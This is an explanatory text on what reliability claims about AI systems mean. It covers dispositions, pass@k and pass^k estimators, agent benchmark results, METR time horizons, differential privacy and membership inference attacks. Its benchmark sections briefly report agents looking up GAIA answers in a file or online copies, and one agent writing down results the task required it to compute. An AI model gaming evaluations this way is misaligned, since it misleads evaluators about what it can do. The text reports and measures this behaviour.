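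For an AI system, a complete case is an input together with everything else that decides the run, such as the random draws, the other requests in the batch and the tool outputs. If input x occurs with frequency q(x) and the system passes on it at rate p(x), the complete cases in which it passes on x have a total weight of q(x)p(x). The sum of these weights over all inputs is E[p(x)], the average pass rate. Vetter's argument for a single proportion is therefore, in effect, an argument for the average.

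The average has two advantages for an auditor. A simple test can estimate it directly, because each run on a randomly chosen input is a sample of one complete case. The average also reflects how reliable the system is on each input. Manley and Wasserman say that a very high chance of breaking should count more towards fragility than a moderately high one. The average captures the difference between chances of 0.91 and 0.99, which a threshold of 0.9 ignores.

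Systems A and B come out equal because they have the same average, even though their failures are very different. The same can happen with glasses. Suppose one glass has a 99% chance of breaking in each of 70% of drops and never breaks in the rest, while another has a 69.3% chance of breaking in every drop. Both break in 69.3% of complete cases. If "fragile" requires at least a 90% chance of breaking in at least 60% of drops, only the first glass is fragile.

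This difference may not matter to someone packing the glasses, but it should matter to an auditor, because an operator can send a few bad inputs to staff but can't do the same with failures that may occur on any input. Vetter asks defenders of two thresholds to show this sort of benefit. The auditor can accept Vetter's single proportion as a measure of *how strongly* a system is disposed to follow the policy, but still needs the two-threshold description to know where it will fail.

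An example in Vetter's *Dispositions without Conditionals* supports this. Ann gets angry whenever someone shouts at her and at no other time. Betty sometimes gets angry when someone shouts at her, stares at her, politely tells her to wait, or doesn't give her the dessert she wanted. Even if both get angry in about the same proportion of cases, Vetter considers Betty more irascible, partly because her anger is harder to avoid. Ann resembles system B and Betty resembles system A.

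Vetter handles the example by counting over as varied a sample of cases as possible. Suppose shouting makes up half of all cases, and Betty gets angry half the time in every kind of case. Each woman then gets angry in 50% of cases. In a sample that gives equal weight to ten kinds of situation, Ann's share drops to 10% while Betty's stays at 50%.

However, a varied sample doesn't always distinguish Ann from Betty. If Betty got angry only one time in ten in each kind of situation, both women would score 10%. People could avoid Ann's anger by not shouting, but they would have no similar way to avoid Betty's. A single proportion can't show this difference, however carefully one chooses the sample.

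### What makes a proportion suitable

Vetter illustrates how much the suitable proportion can vary. In an everyday context, a typical fragile thing might break in at least 70% of drops. Fred, an example from Manley and Wasserman, is disposed to become violent in the evening but does so on only about a third of evenings. If fragility is instead the disposition to break, counting all situations and not just drops, the proportion may be under 1%, because glasses spend most of their time in cupboards or in careful hands.

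Some of this variation comes only from the choice of condition. A glass that breaks in 70% of drops, and at no other time, breaks in 0.7% of all situations if one situation in a hundred is a drop. The refund assistant's average likewise changed with the share of late returns. But the choice of condition doesn't explain all the variation. "In the evening" is as definite a condition as "when dropped", yet violence on a third of evenings is enough for a violent disposition, presumably because even occasional violence matters a great deal.

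Vetter therefore asks what the proportion must be suitable *for*. Answering that it must be suitable for making the statement true would be circular. If the proportion can be anything from just above zero to just below one, the theory hardly explains what dispositions have in common. Van Rooij and Schulz add that a theory this vague is hard to test, because one can make almost any example fit by choosing another proportion.

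In *Dispositions without Conditionals*, Vetter proposes defining a disposition only by the behavior it produces, without a triggering condition. On this view, a fragile thing is one that can easily break. She compares four words that differ in how many cases they require the behavior to occur in, and each corresponds to a claim about leaks.

| Word | What it requires | Similar claim about an AI system |
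|---|---|---|
| Breakable | Breaks in at least one case | "It can leak" |
| Fragile | Breaks in a few cases | "It is leaky" |
| Robust | Stays intact in most cases | "It keeps data private" |
| Unbreakable | Stays intact in every case | "It never leaks" |

A thing can be "fragile" if it breaks in a low proportion of cases, so "robust", which is roughly the negation of "fragile", requires it to hold up in a high proportion. The low threshold for words like "fragile" explains why people can call a system leaky when it leaks in 2% of runs, since they don't mean that it usually leaks. A developer who replies that the system kept the data private in 98% of runs is correct but hasn't answered the complaint.

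van Rooij and Schulz object that mere possibility is too weak for some of these words. Almost any substance will dissolve in metal that is hot enough, but that doesn't make it soluble. They suggest that dispositions involve a comparison between kinds of thing. In the first version of their theory, things of kind k are disposed to m in condition C if the difference

P(m | k, C) − P(m | not k, C)

is well above zero. Suppose one illness spreads in 5% of contacts and comparable illnesses spread in 0.1%. The first is contagious by this standard, although 95% of contacts don't spread it. The proportion is now suitable for something definite, namely telling one kind of thing from another.

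The comparison works for descriptions such as "flammable" or "leaky", but not for rules. If every assistant on the market wrongly refunded one late return in ten, this assistant would be no different from the others, but the shop would still be losing money on refunds its policy forbids.

Another objection to counting cases is that there are infinitely many ways to drop a glass, and infinite sets can be equal in size even when one seems much larger. Manley and Wasserman, as Vetter quotes them, give the example of a line, which has as many points between 1 and 2 meters as between 2 and 100 meters, though a randomly selected point is far more likely to fall in the longer stretch. Length is a natural measure for points on a line, but drops have no equally obvious one. One could weight all heights equally or by how often people drop things from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds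 that the weights are also supposed to depend on the context and on how close each case is to actuality, and it doubts that ordinary speakers could know such a standard.

Vetter avoids the infinite sets by using her finite, varied sample. She admits there may be no single best sample, but thinks this matters little as long as reasonable samples give similar results in clear cases.

A language model with a length limit has finitely many possible inputs, but nearly all of them are gibberish that no customer would send, so an auditor has to weight them rather than count them equally. The input distribution supplies these weights. Weighting by actual use shows how often customers will meet a failure, while giving each kind of request equal weight, as in Vetter's varied sample, shows how widely failures are spread across kinds of request.

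### Words that tolerate no exceptions

How often a thing must behave a certain way to have a disposition may depend partly on the meaning of the word for that disposition. In *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates*, Kennedy and McNally distinguish two broad types of adjective. A *relative* adjective, such as "expensive", depends on a comparison. The Mars Pathfinder mission was cheap for a space mission but expensive compared with a mountain bike. An *absolute* adjective has a fixed standard at one end of a scale. "Bent" has a minimum standard, so a rod with any bend is bent, while "straight" has a maximum standard, so a straight rod has no bend.

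If an adjective goes naturally with "completely" or "100%", that is a sign that its scale has a maximum. Kennedy and McNally find "100% pure" acceptable and "100% impure" odd, which suggests that purity has an upper limit and impurity does not. The upper limit of purity is the zero point of impurity, so by this standard pure water contains no dirt, and even a trace makes it impure.

Comparisons provide another test, which follows from the definitions. If rod A is more bent than rod B, then A has some bend, so it is bent. If A is straighter than B, then B isn't straight. But if Ann is taller than Betty, it doesn't follow that Ann is tall or that Betty isn't. Van Rooij and Schulz observe that "fragile" behaves like "tall", since a champagne glass can be more fragile than an ordinary glass even when both are fragile. The standard for "fragile" also changes with context. Vetter notes that something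 that counts as fragile in aeronautics may not count as fragile at home.

The evidence is mixed on whether something "safe" must involve no danger at all. Kennedy and McNally accept "completely safe" and reject "completely dangerous", the same pattern as "pure" and "impure", which suggests that it must. But driving can be more dangerous than taking the train without being dangerous, so "dangerous", unlike "bent", doesn't have a minimum standard.

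Loose talk may explain part of this. Kennedy and McNally point out that people call a large theater empty when a few people are in it. On one account they discuss, the statement is strictly false but close enough to the truth for the purpose. "The assistant is safe" could work the same way, if speakers say it when they consider the remaining risk small enough to ignore. How small the risk must be depends on how much harm a failure would do. The manager and the auditor who disagreed about the refund assistant may both understand "follows the policy" as a rule without exceptions and disagree only about how loosely one may speak.

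*Honest* sets a stricter standard for an answer than for a person. An answer that contains a deliberate falsehood isn't honest, but someone who once pretended to like a birthday present can still be an honest person. "The model is honest" could therefore mean that every answer is honest or that the model has a record that would earn a person the same description. Someone who takes it the first way may feel misled if only the second is true.

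*Biased* behaves like "bent". If one coin is more biased than another, it is biased, and a coin that lands heads 51% of the time is slightly biased. "Unbiased" therefore permits no deviation in the coin's probabilities, but it doesn't restrict the outcome of any particular toss. A fair coin lands heads five times in a row about 3% of the time. Similarly, a model can be even-handed because it refuses both kinds of request at the same rate, and still refuse only one of the two requests in some pairs. A strict word therefore doesn't always require every run to pass, because it may only require the difference between two rates to be zero.

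### How psychologists measure traits in people

Human behavior also varies from one occasion to the next, and psychologists have long argued about whether personality traits exist despite this. In 1968 Walter Mischel argued that measures of a person's behavior in different situations seldom correlate above about 0.3. In 1979 Seymour Epstein replied that averages over many occasions are much more stable than a measurement from a single occasion.

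A standard formula, named after Spearman and Brown, shows how strong this effect can be. If behavior on any two single days has a correlation of r, the averages of two separate sets of k days have a correlation of

r_k = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.3 and k = 14, this gives 4.2/4.9, or about 0.86. Two weeks of observation can therefore predict another two weeks well, even though one day of observation predicts the next day poorly.

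In 2001, William Fleeson reported studies in which participants recorded their behavior repeatedly during two to three weeks of ordinary life. A typical person showed nearly every level of traits such as extraversion, yet people's averages were almost perfectly stable. Fleeson proposed treating a trait as a distribution of momentary states. Extraverts are sometimes quiet, but their distribution is centered higher than other people's. He also found that people differed consistently in how much their behavior varied, which an average alone would not show.

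So a language model can have a stable trait even if its responses vary. A developer could reasonably call one model more talkative than another based on averages. But averaging makes only the average more predictable, not the next run. A cashier who steals from the till one day in a hundred may have a very stable record over the years, but the employer still wouldn't call that cashier honest.

### Whether language models behave steadily enough to have beliefs

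The same question comes up when people say that a language model believes or wants something. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, divide it into whether such models have internal representations of the world and whether they have robust dispositions to act. They consider the evidence for representations strong. One of their examples is Othello-GPT, a model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Separate classifiers could predict from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7%.

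They leave the question about action open because they think the crucial issue is whether a model's outputs are "stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals". A model's behavior in games suggests that its outputs might be that stable, but they don't find the data decisive. Some skeptics who deny that models understand anything also cite instability, pointing out that a model may agree with contradictory premises in different conversations.

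Vetter asks what a proportion should be suitable for. One answer, based on Goldstein and Levinstein's standard, is that it should be high enough for the goal to be the best explanation of the behavior. The outputs can still vary, just as a chess player can open every game differently and want to win each time. An assistant that words its escalations of late returns in many different ways could have a stable aim, provided that it does escalate them. Random failures to escalate while everything else works mean that the disposition is weaker, whereas failures that occur only when the staff inbox is offline mean that something outside the assistant has masked it.

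The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's account of belief also allows for exceptions. On his view, believing something means largely fitting a stereotype, a cluster of dispositions that people associate with the belief. Someone who believes that a shop closes at six tends to say so, to arrive before then, and to be surprised if it is open at seven. An occasional lapse doesn't show that the person lacks the belief. If someone fits only part of the stereotype, there may be no correct yes-or-no answer to whether they hold the belief, and it is better to describe which parts fit.

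Suppose the refund assistant correctly states the thirty-day limit whenever a customer asks, but refunds one late return in ten. On an account like Schwitzgebel's, that might be close enough to say that it believes the limit is thirty days, if a system of this kind can have beliefs at all. If it states the limit correctly but refunds late returns whenever a customer mentions a lawyer, saying that it believes the limit is thirty days would leave out the effect of mentioning a lawyer, which the shop most needs to know about.

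## Measuring consistency by repeating the same task

Psychologists measure how consistent a person's behavior is by recording it on many occasions. Similarly, testers of AI agents give an agent the same task several times and count the passes. They usually summarize the results as pass@1, pass@k or pass^k, which can rank the same agents in different orders.

### Passing once and passing every time

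Suppose an agent passes a task with probability p and its runs are independent. For k runs,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of the k runs passes, and pass^k is the chance that they all do. For a whole benchmark, testers average each number over the tasks. When k is 1, both formulas give p, so pass@1 is the average pass rate. If the refund assistant escalates a late return in 90% of runs, its pass@10 on that request is almost 100% and its pass^10 is about 35%.

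Pass@k became popular through code generation. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen, Tworek and colleagues had a model write many programs for each problem and ran automatic tests on them. A programmer who has such tests can keep a program that works, so it makes sense to count a problem as solved if at least one attempt succeeds.

A customer service agent can't discard a failed attempt after it has paid a refund. In 2024, Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced *τ-bench*, a benchmark in which agents help simulated customers of a shop and an airline, and pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, passed fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 on the shop tasks was below 25%.

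Pass^k gets stricter as k grows. A task contributes at least one half to pass^k only if its pass rate is at least 2^(−1/k), which is about 0.92 for k = 8 and 0.97 for k = 20. Pass^20 is therefore roughly the share of tasks with a pass rate above 97%, with partial credit for those just below. It is similar to the "threshold on most inputs" reading. Pass@20 is closer to the weakest reading, because an agent that passes a task one time in ten still has an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts.

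### Two ways to estimate pass^k

Testers don't know p, so they have to estimate pass^k from n runs, of which c passed. The first method uses

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. This is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only passes. The second method, the *plug-in* estimate, is (c/n)^k. It treats the observed pass rate as if it were the true one.

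The two estimates can differ widely. If an agent passes eight of ten runs and k is 8, the first method gives 1/45, or 2.2%, because only one of the 45 ways to choose eight runs out of ten leaves out both failures. The second, the plug-in estimate, gives 0.8⁸, or 16.8%, because it treats each of the eight runs as an independent draw with a 20% chance of failure.

The plug-in answer of 16.8% is exactly right for an agent with a true pass rate of 0.8, but a tester who runs that agent ten times won't always see eight passes. The table shows what each method would give.

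| Passes in ten runs | How often this happens if p = 0.8 | First method | Plug-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 26.8% | 20% | 43.0% |
| 8 | 30.2% | 2.2% | 16.8% |
| 7 or fewer | 32.2% | 0% | 5.8% or less |
| Average over all results | | 16.8% | 28.7% |

The first method is *unbiased*, meaning its average over many repetitions of the test equals the true value. Its estimate has to be low when eight of the ten runs pass, to offset the 100% it gives when all ten pass by luck. The plug-in estimate is too high on average, because good luck raises the eighth power of the pass rate more than equally bad luck lowers it. With only ten runs of a single task, neither method is much use. Over hundreds of tasks, the unbiased method's errors largely cancel out, but the plug-in method's upward bias remains.

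### Twenty runs on 507 business tasks

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 507 business tasks, running each model 20 times on each task. The benchmark, Thinkingbox-Bench, covers an online shop, travel bookings, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. In each run, an agent talks to a simulated user and works with a database. Software then compares the final database with the correct one, so an agent fails if it updates the wrong record or makes an extra change. In 30 of the tasks, a language model also checks the agent's final reply.

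| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | Published pass^20 | Tasks passed in all 20 runs | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 79.09% | 47.53% | 241 (47.53%) | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 91.12% | 30.62% | 128 (25.25%) | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 71.01% | 46.89% | 231 (45.56%) | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 93.89% | 17.60% | 68 (13.41%) | 31 |
| Grok-4.3 | 14.38% | 45.96% | 0.72% | 0 (0%) | 274 |

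Claude Opus 5 has the highest pass@1, at 66.5%, and it passed almost half of the tasks in all 20 runs. If its pass rate were 66.5% on every task, its pass^20 would be only about 0.03% (0.665²⁰), so its pass rates must differ greatly from task to task. The 106 tasks it never passed account for about 62% of its failed runs.

GPT-6 Astra ranks fifth on pass@1 but second on pass^20. Its average is nearly the same as Kimi-K3's, but it gave the same verdict in all 20 runs on three quarters of the tasks, while Kimi-K3 did so on about one fifth. About 70% of Astra's failed runs were on tasks it never passed, compared with 14% of Kimi-K3's. Astra is therefore more like system B, which always fails on particular inputs, and Kimi-K3 is more like system A, which can fail on any input.

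As with system B, an operator could give staff the tasks that Astra can't do. Kimi-K3, with a pass@20 of 93.89%, might do better if allowed to retry after a failure, but this works only if someone can recognize the failure before it does any damage. Li and colleagues found that failures were hard to recognize from the outside. Of 79,853 failed runs by 12 models, 67% ended normally after a call that changes data, with no error message in the last tool reply.

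The paper describes its pass^20 figures as plug-in estimates. When k equals the number of runs, the unbiased estimate is the share of tasks that the model passed every time, so readers can compare the two methods. A task with 19 passes in 20 runs counts as zero in the unbiased estimate but as 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, in the plug-in estimate. This is why Grok-4.3 has a pass^20 above zero although it passed no task all 20 times. For Kimi-K3, the two estimates differ by about four percentage points.

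There is no difference for Claude Opus 5. Its published 47.53% is exactly 241/507, so it seems to be the unbiased estimate, contrary to the description. The plug-in figure would be at least as high, so Opus 5 would stay in first place. But its lead over Astra is small under either method, and the published 95% confidence intervals for the two models overlap almost completely.

Some failures may not be the agent's fault. Li and colleagues count technical errors, such as a failed connection to the model, as failed runs. Each task also has only one correct final database state, although they tried to exclude tasks with several defensible solutions. A task that a model never passes may be too hard for it or may contain an unnoticed error.

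The simulated user's wording also changes from run to run, so pass^20 covers a range of conversations. The simulated user is itself a language model and may sometimes make things up. If it invents an order number, for example, even a perfectly consistent agent could fail. In an audit of 19,390 of its replies, two other models flagged 6.3% for claims that the available information didn't support, but human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flags in a sample of 60.

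### Scoring consistency separately from accuracy

A low pass^k can mean that an agent is erratic or that it can't do the tasks. Rabanser and colleagues tried to measure reliability separately from accuracy. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on each of 165 GAIA tasks and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out τ-bench's other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

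They also reworded the instructions, changed data formats, made tools fail on purpose, and asked the agents how confident they were in their results. From all this they calculated twelve scores in four groups: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The overall reliability score is the average of the first three groups. They kept safety separate because an average could hide rare but severe failures.

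Their main finding is that reliability has improved much less than accuracy. Over 24 months of model releases, the overall reliability score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA.

One of the twelve scores is outcome consistency, the average of (2p − 1)², which is as high for an agent that always fails as for one that always passes. In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate of the 15 agents passes 16.7% of the time and has an outcome consistency of 0.80, while another agent passes 66.5% of the time and scores 0.69.

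The score also depends on accuracy, which gives very weak and very strong agents an advantage over those in the middle. If A is an agent's average pass rate, its outcome consistency can't be lower than (2A − 1)², because the mean of a square is at least the square of the mean. An agent with an average pass rate of 16.7% therefore scores at least 0.44 however its passes are distributed, while one with an average of 50% could score 0.

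The number of runs also affects the score. With K runs, the measured score is too high by 4p(1 − p)/K on average, because the observed pass rate varies around the true one. For a task with p = 0.5, the expected score is 0.2 with five runs and 0.05 with twenty. Testers comparing outcome consistency between studies should therefore check that the studies used the same number of runs.

The formula corrects a mistake in the preprint that four readers reported independently. The researchers had divided the variance between runs by the largest variance possible at the same success rate, but they calculated the variance with a formula that multiplies it by K/(K − 1), or 1.25 for five runs. Whenever an agent both passed and failed a task, the ratio was above 1 and the consistency score came out negative, so the software replaced it with zero. An agent that passed four times out of five and one that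 passed three times therefore both scored zero, while the corrected formula gives them 0.36 and 0.04.

Princeton University also describes repairs to the GAIA test. Before the repairs, agents could find the answers in a file on the test computer or in copies of the benchmark online. An agent that looks up the answers may be accurate and consistent without being able to do the tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues also answer the objection that consistency isn't always desirable by suggesting that users reweight the scores or leave out those that don't suit their purpose. After reviewers' comments, they considered changing the paper's title to make clear that it measures reliability and doesn't define it, but they kept the title because others were already citing the preprint.

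Accuracy and reliability are on different scales, which is a harder problem for their main finding. In the tracker's table, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. The robustness scores compare an agent's accuracy under difficult conditions with its own normal accuracy, so a weak agent can score close to 1 if its accuracy doesn't drop. The least accurate agent has a robustness of 0.92, which leaves little room for better agents to improve on it. Reliability would therefore seem to rise slowly even if agents were improving quickly. The scores for individual tasks are better evidence that inconsistency persists, since no agent in the table has an outcome consistency above 0.87.

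### Steady averages and unstable tasks

A company choosing an agent from a leaderboard may care less about the agent's average score than about whether it will pass the same tasks again. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) tested this with five agents on 50 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. Each agent attempted every task five times. They used the benchmark's thresholds to classify each score as pass, partial or fail.

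GPT-5.6 Sol's results fell into more than one of these bands on 18% of the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's on 46%. The other three agents were in between. Yet over all 50 tasks, the mean score was at most 0.03 higher than in the original runs, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the repeat runs, agents tended to score lower on unstable tasks they had originally passed and higher on those they had failed, so the changes canceled out.

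Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because an unstable task that originally passed must have at least one lower result among its repeats. The pattern still matters to anyone who relies on a particular result. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol originally got full marks for annotating clinical variants, but its five repeats scored 1, 1, 0, 1 and 0.

Sediqin and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each task in a larger set of 87. It passed 19.3% of all runs (pass@1). It passed 24 tasks (27.6%) at least once (pass@5), but only 12 (13.8%) every time (pass^5), so it was inconsistent on half of the tasks it could do at all.

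Five runs are too few to label a task as stable with much confidence. An agent with a true pass rate of 95% passes all five runs 77% of the time, so most such tests would miss its occasional failures. In the study, Sonnet's results varied on 25.3% of the 87 tasks. When the researchers ran a separate series of tests with the same settings on 50 tasks chosen at random from the 87, the results varied on 23 of them (46.0%), where about 13 would be expected. Chance may explain some of this difference, and the conditions may also have changed between the two series.

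Stability also depends on the benchmark. On Agents' Last Exam, Claude Opus 5.5 varied on 38% of the tasks, compared with 22% for the older Opus 5. But on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, Opus 5.5 varied less than Opus 5.

An agent could have a perfect pass^k even if its passes are undeserved. Besides repeating the runs, the study reran the benchmark's grading software, looked for evidence that the agent had computed its answers, and checked its claims of success. Of 84 original passes, 34 survived both the regrading and the repeated runs, and only 19 survived all four checks. In 10 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 18 passes, the agent reached its answer without a traceable computation, for example by writing down a result that the task required it to calculate.

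### Why an agent passes once and fails the next time

Random sampling is only one cause of inconsistency. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested agents on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, and found that the agents still varied when sampling randomness was removed. They also studied unclear instructions and changes of plan. One of their agents, which ran on GPT-5, completed about 78% of the tasks in at least one of ten runs but only about 36% in all ten.

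To test the effect of unclear instructions, they rewrote the tasks to state what the grading software would check. The share of tasks that each agent completed in all three runs rose:

| Agent | Original instructions | Clearer instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.4% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% |

Some of the original inconsistency therefore came from the test. If a request has two reasonable interpretations and the software accepts only one, an agent that varies its choice between runs will pass some and fail others. Clearer instructions can also help an agent pass more often without making it more consistent. Kimi's average pass rate rose from 50.8% to 55.5%, but its pass^3 remained about 70% of its average.

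The researchers also let agents try again up to five times after a failure. When GPT-5 was told only that it had failed, its pass^3 was 55.7%, slightly lower than with clear instructions and a single attempt. When a simulated user also explained what was wrong, its pass^3 was 63.2%. The simulated user had access to information from the grading software, which a real customer wouldn't have.

Changing how agents planned had a less uniform effect. Making an agent write a plan in advance and follow it in every run did not consistently improve on ordinary runs. The researchers then gave agents plans that drew on their earlier successes and failures at the same task. After two rounds, GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 57.6% to 65.1% and Kimi's from 38.2% to 42.4%. Claude's fell after the first round and then largely recovered. The researchers suspect that Claude's tendency to solve tasks with code led to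 changes that the reviewing software had trouble detecting, which left its advice incomplete.

These results suggest different remedies for the refund assistant. If it pays some late returns because the policy doesn't specify whether the thirty days start at purchase or delivery, the shop should clarify the policy. If it sometimes checks the date before paying and sometimes afterwards, a fixed procedure may help. The shop can't tell from the pass rate alone which problem it has.

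### How the required success rate changes a capability claim

Testers have to decide what success rate counts as being able to do a task, even if they don't repeat it many times. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes capability as a *time horizon*. METR records how long tasks take skilled people, then fits a curve of how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate, and the 80% time horizon is the length at which it predicts 80%.

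In late 2025, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% time horizon of only 27 minutes. Both figures come from the first version of METR's task suite, which it replaced with Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026. The model could therefore fairly be described as able to do tasks that take people nearly five hours or tasks that take them half an hour, depending on the success rate required.

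The choice of success rate can also change which model looks better. METR's estimates for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max were 2 hours 42 minutes at 50% and 32 minutes at 80%. Opus 4.5 was well ahead at 50% and slightly behind at 80%. Its 50% estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

METR's curve is logistic, so the odds of success change by the same factor each time the task length doubles. A 50% success rate is odds of 1 to 1, and an 80% success rate is odds of 4 to 1. For Opus 4.5, quadrupling the odds required tasks about eleven times shorter. On the same curve, the 90% time horizon would be about 7 minutes and the 99% horizon about 7 seconds. Extending the curve as far as 99% is unwise, because few tests include enough very short tasks to check the result.

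A time horizon is an average over tasks of similar length, so it doesn't show whether a model fails like system A or like system B. Someone who wants to delegate a particular five-hour task would have to run that task, or close variants of it, repeatedly to find out how consistently the model completes it.

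## Guarantees for each person and guarantees across a population

An average over many tasks is of little help to someone with one task to delegate. Patients and job applicants have the same problem with a system that works well for most people, because each has only their own case. Researchers in data privacy, statistical prediction and algorithmic fairness have had to decide whether a guarantee should hold for each person or only across a population. They made different choices, partly because they control different sources of randomness.

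### A privacy bound for every person

Suppose a clinic publishes the exact number of its patients who have a certain disease. Someone who knows every patient's diagnosis except Alice's can subtract the known cases from the total and learn whether she has it. In *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, Dwork, McSherry and colleagues describe a remedy in which a trusted server adds random noise to the true answer before releasing it.

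*Differential privacy* limits how much the released output can depend on any one person. Two datasets are *neighboring* if they differ in one person's record. A *mechanism* M is a randomized procedure that turns a dataset into an output. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for all neighboring datasets D and D′ and every set of outputs S. The university lecture notes *Lecture 2* give the definition in this form. Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy.

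The inequality has to hold for every possible dataset, every person whose record might change, and every set of outputs, however unlikely. The definition includes no distribution over inputs, so the only probability is over the random numbers that the mechanism draws. A patient with a very rare disease therefore gets the same bound as everyone else. The definition resembles a per-input threshold claim, but it compares the output probabilities for two inputs, so a single run can't show whether a mechanism satisfies it.

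The best-known example, *randomized response*, is older than the definition. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed it in 1965 for surveys with embarrassing questions. In a common version, a survey asks people whether they have ever cheated on their taxes, and each respondent secretly flips a coin. If it lands heads, they tell the truth. If it lands tails, they flip again and say yes for heads and no for tails. Someone who has cheated says yes with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and someone who hasn't says yes with probability 1/4, so each person gives the true answer with probability 3/4.

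A cheat is three times as likely as an honest taxpayer to say yes, and a third as likely to say no. This means e^ε = 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, and δ = 0. In general, the probability of a true answer is e^ε/(1 + e^ε). OpenDP's *Randomized Response Surveys* uses this relationship to explain ε to a non-technical audience and notes that theorists often recommend an ε of about 1. At ε = 1, an answer is true about 73% of the time.

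The bound means that Alice's answer can change anyone's odds that she cheated by at most a factor of three, whatever else they know. Suppose her neighbor thought there was a 10% chance that she had cheated, which is odds of 1 to 9. If she says yes, the odds triple to 3 to 9, or 25%. A neighbor who started at 50% would end at 75%.

The survey can still measure the population accurately, even though no single answer is reliable. If a share π of people have cheated, the expected share of yes answers is 1/4 + π/2. If 40% of 10,000 respondents say yes, the estimate for π is 30%, with a standard error of about one percentage point.

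Repetition weakens the protection. If Alice answers the same question twice with fresh coin flips, two yeses are nine times as likely from a cheat as from an honest taxpayer, so ε doubles. After ten answers, the ratio can reach 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. Repeated runs help an attacker identify Alice's true answer for the same reason they help an auditor estimate a pass rate. This matters in practice because most of the research concerns a single database that people analyze many times, as Dwork and Roth (2014) observe in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*.

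A small δ limits the risk to each person but can still allow a mechanism that exposes someone on every run. Suppose a mechanism picks one of n patients at random and publishes that patient's entire file. Changing Alice's record affects the output only if the mechanism picks Alice, which happens with probability 1/n. The mechanism therefore satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, so practitioners choose a δ far below 1/n.

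Some vendors claim more than the definition of differential privacy supports. NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of a software vendor who guarantees that no one will be able to re-identify a person in the database. Differential privacy limits how much an observer can learn from the output, but it doesn't make a correct guess impossible. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is NIST's advice on how to assess such claims.

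### Why average accuracy is a poor measure of privacy

Developers can also apply differential privacy when they train a model. The dataset is then the training data, and the output is the trained model. The guarantee relies on randomness in the training, so varied replies alone don't make an assistant differentially private.

Auditors often test a model's privacy with a *membership inference attack*, in which an attacker uses the model to guess whether a given record was in its training data. If the model was trained on the records of a cancer clinic's patients, membership alone reveals a diagnosis. Researchers used to score these attacks mainly by their average accuracy on an equal mix of members and non-members, where random guessing scores 50%.

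Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that this average measures the wrong thing. They imagined an attack A that is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random for the rest, and an attack B that is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, but A completely breaches the privacy of that 0.1%, while B is practically useless.

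They found a similar problem in a real attack, which guesses that an image was in the training data if the model's error on it is low. They trained an image classifier on 25,000 images and kept another 25,000 as non-members. The attack was right 60% of the time overall. Among the 1% of images with the lowest error, which should have been the most likely members, it was right only 48% of the time, while among the 1% with the highest error it was right every time. It could reliably tell which images were not in the training data, which is much less of a threat to privacy than identifying those that were.

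Carlini and colleagues recommended reporting an attack's *true-positive rate* at a very low *false-positive rate*, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attack identifies, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly labels as members. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the low-error attack identified no members. They also built a stronger attack by training many extra models, some with the record in question and some without it, and checking which group the target model resembled. This attack identified about ten times as many members at low false-positive rates as earlier attacks did.

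This measure has a direct connection to differential privacy. If S is the set of models for which the attacker answers "member", the definition gives

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

With ε = ln 3 and δ = 0, an attacker with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can identify at most 0.3% of members. If an attack identifies 10% of members at the same false-positive rate, ε must be at least ln 100, or about 4.6, assuming δ is negligible and ignoring sampling error.

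Recent audits have largely adopted the measure. *LeakBoost* (2026) describes focusing on low false-positive rates as the convention and reports an average over all rates mainly for comparison with older studies. *ImpMIA* (2025) gives the same reason as Carlini and colleagues, that an attack with a modest average score can still be a severe breach for a few people.

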